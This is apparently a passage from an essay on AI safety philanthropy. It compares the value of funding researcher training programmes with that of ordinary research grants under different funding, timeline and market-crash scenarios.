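- The grant trains 20 people at $50,000 each. Sixteen go on to work in AI safety, the same 80% that MATS reports, but eight of them would have found a way in without it. The field gains eight researchers.
- Each of the eight works for three years, at a cost to other donors of $300,000 a year.
- If the new money arrives, the field's spending doubles and the next dollar does half as much good as today. A dollar spent on one of these extra researchers still does as much good as a dollar does now.
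- If it doesn't arrive, the number of jobs stays the same. Two of the eight get one, and each does 20% more good than the person who would otherwise have had the job.

If the new money arrives, other donors spend $7.2 million on the eight researchers. Without the training grant, that money would have gone to projects half as good, so the grant adds as much good as $3.6 million of ordinary research grants today. If the new money doesn't arrive, donors spend $1.8 million on the two who find jobs, and a 20% improvement on that spending is worth $360,000. An ordinary research grant of $1 million would do $1 million of good in either case. Training is therefore the better choice if the chance of new money is above about 20%.

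| Researchers the field gains | Good done if the money arrives | Good done if it doesn't | Chance of new money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $3.6m | $0.36m | 20% |
| 4 | $1.8m | $0.18m | 51% |
| 2 | $0.9m | $0.09m | Training is never better |

The number of people who work in AI safety only because of a training programme matters as much as the forecast. Donors can gauge this by asking the programme what its rejected applicants went on to do. If most of them found work in AI safety anyway, the programme may be adding very little, however impressive its graduates are.

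The grant's value also depends on AI timelines. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez (2026) says AI could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. If the eight researchers had only one useful year each, the grant would do $1.2 million of good with the new money and $120,000 without it, so the money would have to be about 81% likely to arrive to justify the grant. A donor who expects such short timelines should usually fund people who can start at once, such as the mathematicians Tsimerman wants to hire, or computing power that existing teams need.

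Hiring more grantmakers brings results sooner. Suppose a new grantmaker gives away $30 million that would otherwise have stayed invested for a year at 7%. If the field's spending grows 1.6 times in that year and the share rule holds, giving the money a year earlier does as much good as about $10 million in extra grants today, and costs one salary. If the field's spending stays flat, the delay does no harm by this measure, and the grantmaker is useful only for choosing better projects.

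The new money could also arrive and then vanish. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked a few people who know the field how likely leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything. Such a crash would leave trainees competing for few jobs, much as happened in 2023 to people who had changed careers for FTX's money.

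A donor can limit the damage by funding skills that are useful elsewhere, such as management or cybersecurity, and by copying the structure of Resolution's grant. She could pay for the first cohort now and promise to fund a second only if most people in the first find work.
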